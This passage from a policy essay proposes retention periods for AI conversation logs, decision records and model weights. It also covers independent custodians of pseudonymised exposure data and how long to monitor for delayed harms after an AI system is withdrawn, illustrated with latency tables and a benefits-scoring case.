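| Trace | Period | Exists when the harm is recognised | Exists 6 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 year, longer under a hold | 24% | 0% |
| Conversations of a random 1% of users, with consent | 10 years | 95% of cases in the sample | 76% of cases in the sample |
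| Inputs and results of decisions about people | 10 years | 95% | 76% |
| Exposure records, model weights and settings | 30 years | Over 99% | 99% |

These periods are judgements, and better data on latency could change any of them. The scheme keeps traces longest when they are small, hard to replace and least personal. It mainly disadvantages people harmed by something specific a chatbot said. After a year, the exposure record could show that someone used a certain version for three hours a day, but they could not prove what the chatbot told them unless they had saved the conversation themselves.

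The care worker would do better because her decision log would last until September 2037, more than three years after the inquiry's finding. If the log were lost, investigators could use the exposure record to identify the version that scored her claim, then run the saved model on her application.

These retention periods offer little protection if the company fails or sells its records. An outside custodian, such as a national archive or statistics office, could hold the records that need to be kept longest. The company would replace each name with a code before handing over the exposure records. A separate body would keep the key that links codes to names, so neither it nor the custodian could identify a user on its own. To test for a harm, the body holding the key would match the codes to court or hospital records. Analysts would receive only counts, such as the number of evictions among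 people scored by each version of the system.

If the law made the custodian the owner of these records, a bankrupt company could not sell them, and a company under suspicion could not quietly delete them. Evidence held outside a company has helped before, as the records of the miners' benevolent fund did at Wittenoom.

A custodian that held records for many AI companies would be a tempting target for hackers and governments. Keeping the encryption key at a separate organisation protects the records if one of the two is breached, but not if a court can give orders to both. The custodian would need a statute that bars other uses of the data. It would also need money for decades of storage, which companies could pay when they deposit the records. They would have to make the deposit while they were still solvent.

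### Monitoring after withdrawal

Withdrawing a system stops new exposures but may not stop harm that is already under way. How long to monitor afterwards depends on the same latency distribution. If someone first exposed on the last day is harmed, the harm will appear within *M* years with probability *F*(*M*). People exposed earlier have had more time to fall ill or lose their homes, so a larger share of the harm to them will already have appeared.

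Suppose a chatbot gains new users at a constant rate for four years and the provider then withdraws it. With the same lognormal latencies, the shares of harm recognised by the end of monitoring are:

| Years of monitoring after withdrawal | Users who started on the last day | All users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 5 | 82% | 89% |
| 10 | 95% | 96% |

More than half of the harm would occur after the system was withdrawn, and the share would be larger if use had been growing. This assumes that past use continues to cause harm after people stop. If the effects of a chatbot wear off, many of the later cases would not happen, and a few years of monitoring may be enough.

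In the benefits case, the agency withdrew the model in October 2034. Under the latency curve assumed for this case, which has a median of 20 months, monitoring would have to continue until about the end of 2039 to cover 95% of the evictions caused by the last refusals, and until early 2043 to cover 99%.

Exposure records have to last longer than the monitoring itself. The record of the chatbot's first user has to survive four years of service, ten years of monitoring, and any investigation that follows. If the investigation takes six years, the total is 20 years. A retention period that starts when the system is withdrawn, like the EU's rule for medicines, would automatically keep early records longer if the system stayed in service longer.

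Stopping monitoring as soon as the harm seems to have ended is risky. Among American women born in the DES years, the excess of cancer disappeared at ages 55 to 59 and returned at 60 to 64. A regulator could set a minimum monitoring period and then extend it until exposed and unexposed people had shown similar rates of harm for several years. Enough people would also have to remain under observation to reveal a difference, because a small group can show no excess by chance.

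The cheapest way to monitor people is to match coded exposure records to existing outcome records once a year. This requires no questionnaires and includes people who have forgotten the product. But existing records don't cover loneliness or the loss of a skill, so researchers would have to survey a sample of former users or test their skills without AI.

For most AI products, the end of exposure will be hard to date because providers usually move users from one version to the next, which may have the same fault. If it does, the monitoring period for the old version should start only when users reach a version without the fault, and investigators may not know which version that is until they find the cause.
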